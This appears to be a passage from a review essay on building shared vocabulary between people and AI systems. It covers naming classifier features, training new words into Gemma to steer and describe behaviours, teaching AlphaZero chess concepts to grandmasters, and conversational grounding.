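Participants agreed less on the names. For each pair, the researchers took the highlights both people had named and matched one person's groups one-to-one with the other's. The matched groups contained 78% of these highlights, and of those, only 57% had equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose". Two people therefore put a highlight in matching groups and gave it equivalent names about 45% of the time. Agreement on names ranged from 98% for the red-winged blackbird to 30% for the green-tailed towhee.

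Most of the differences were in how much a name covers. If "wing" counts as a match for "open wing" or "wing and eye", the names agree for 98% of the highlights in matched groups. But such differences can change how someone corrects the classifier. According to one person's names, the classifier relied on the eye alone for 88% of the photographs of the black-capped vireo. That person might well tell it to consider more of the bird, while someone who had called the same highlights "head" might see nothing to correct.

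The names did not fit the network's own features well either. On average, only 52% of a feature's named highlights belonged to its most common group, so using that group's name for the whole feature would mislabel almost half of them.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that familiar words are the wrong names for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word hides the difference between the human concept and the machine's. For example, researchers once found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from ours.

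Hewitt and colleagues also expect words to settle at a useful level of detail. A complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to understand, while a general remark about its style is too vague to predict much. Chess players handle the same problem with words such as "fork" and "pin", which apply to many positions and can be combined with the rest of the language.

One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models that outperform people will have more concepts that people lack. This may be true of new ideas in chess or biology, but it does not imply that a model's concept of snow will become less like ours.

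Another objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words can express any concept. The paper grants that this may be possible, but replies that long descriptions are clumsy, as life would be without the word "house". The argument therefore supports new words as an efficient tool, but not the stronger claim in the title. The paper also acknowledges that having a word for something does not mean understanding it, because someone still has to find out what the word means.

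### Training a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea mainly on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, called its embedding. They created a new word, w, as follows:

1. Add w to the model's vocabulary, and copy its first embedding from an unrelated word.
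2. Take ordinary questions and add "Give me a w answer" to each. Pair each question with one answer that shows the intended concept, such as a very short one, and one that does not.
3. Change only the embedding of w, so that the model becomes more likely to give the first kind of answer.

In symbols, training looks for

min over E_w of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where E_w is the embedding, x is the question containing w, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two answers, and L is small when the model strongly favours y⁺. Each word took 2,100 training examples. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever w is absent.

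The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. They either requested synonyms or asked twelve open questions, such as what "w answers" are like, and had a larger model condense the replies into one instruction. They checked a description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

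| Intended effect | New word | Full description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The full descriptions usually worked almost as well as the words themselves, even though nobody had trained the model to describe the words. The exception was the word for using "like" often, whose description left out most of the effect.

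Some synonyms made little sense to people but still affected models' answers. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

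Other odd synonyms may simply be left over from the existing words whose embeddings were used as starting points for the new ones. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". A model's description of a new word may therefore reflect both the word's starting embedding and what the model learned in training.

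The check also tests how a description affects the model, not what a reader would learn from it. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. A reader would expect gibberish, which is only one kind of wrong answer. Researchers could test whether people and the model share the meaning by showing people the description and asking them to predict the model's answers.

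A further experiment compared new words with putting five examples in the prompt. The examples worked better for short answers, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the new word. The new word worked better for a concept that is much harder to convey, answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. It succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for the examples.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

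People can also learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for directions that correspond to plans. They kept the directions that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped another AI system choose moves. They then selected chess positions to illustrate each concept.

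Four grandmasters, all among the strongest in the world, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below were calculated from the reported percentages and the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
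|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined number of right answers rose from 13 to 24. But the study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied solutions illustrating other concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for the surprising moves that AlphaZero tends to play. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite the study as showing that people can learn such alien concepts, but 11 extra right answers are not enough to establish that.

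The players' comments give some further support. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, sometimes by going against the usual principles of chess. The player who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four moves before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and could explain why the moves were strong. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

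Chess suits this kind of teaching because AlphaZero's choice of move is a good standard of what is right. The husky classifier's use of snow is also a machine concept, but a person would learn it in order to recognise and reject it.

### Checking understanding in conversation

People rarely define their terms before they talk. In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people understand each other anyway, through a process called grounding. A speaker says something and then looks for evidence that the listener has understood it, such as a nod, a fitting reply or continued attention. If that evidence is missing, the speaker and listener repair the misunderstanding before they go on. They look only for as much evidence as their purpose requires, so a listener may nod at a story but repeat a telephone number digit by digit.

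Over time, speakers settle on particular words for particular things, which Clark called entrainment. *Mind Melds* reports that shared words may in turn bring people's concepts closer together. For example, people who sort colours into the same named categories arrange them more similarly than people who do not.

Most systems that accept corrections do not look for evidence of what the person meant. For example, a person marks a red sports car as irrelevant, and the system retrains without showing how it interpreted the mark. It could show a blue sports car and a red van and let the person choose which of them the correction should affect. The choice would show, before the model changed, whether the person meant the colour or the shape.

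Tests with machines cover parts of this process. In the toy-truck dialogues of Park and colleagues, the teacher could repair the system's misunderstandings, but the two sides had little to negotiate because the script was fixed. The Explanation Navigator, the chatbot that states an explanation's limits, repairs the user's understanding of a chart but does not change the model.

In the study by Furby and colleagues, the people who moved sliders back and forth may have been looking for such evidence on their own initiative, but the system treated each movement as a correction.

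### Cost, control and lasting agreement

The approaches require different amounts and kinds of work from people. In the simulations by Lage and Doshi-Velez, a user made ten quick decisions per concept. The annotators in the naming study each had about 1,500 highlights to work through for 12 species, and CUB has 200 species. A new word needs thousands of examples, but a language model can write them. Teaching three or four chess concepts took hours of close analysis by some of the best players in the world. Dialogue spreads the work out, because people only have to clarify a term when it causes a problem.

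These approaches also differ in whose concepts take priority. When people define the concepts, the model has to use human categories and may lose accuracy, as it did on the restaurant reviews. Naming the model's categories leaves them unchanged but gives people words that fit them only loosely. A new word can stand for either the person's concept or the model's, depending on who chooses the training examples. In explanation-based interaction, the person's concepts should usually take priority in the correction itself, but the person first has to understand the model's concept to know what to correct.

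Retraining is a harder test, because in explanation-based interaction each correction changes the model. A written list of features keeps its meaning when the rest of the model changes, but names for a network's internal features may not, since retraining can change what those features respond to. A new word's meaning may also change, because researchers fit its embedding to a frozen model. "Lack" did carry over from Gemma to Gemini, but nobody had planned that, and it may not happen with the next word. The system would have to check after each update whether its terms still fit.

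A new user may not share the vocabulary that an earlier user helped build. The names that one annotator chose were often not the names that another would have used, and the findings of Marti and colleagues suggest that neither would expect this. Lists and prototypes help because the new user can inspect them and object to a particular entry, such as diabetes under "overweight". If two parties worked out a meaning in conversation and the system didn't store it, the next user has to start again.
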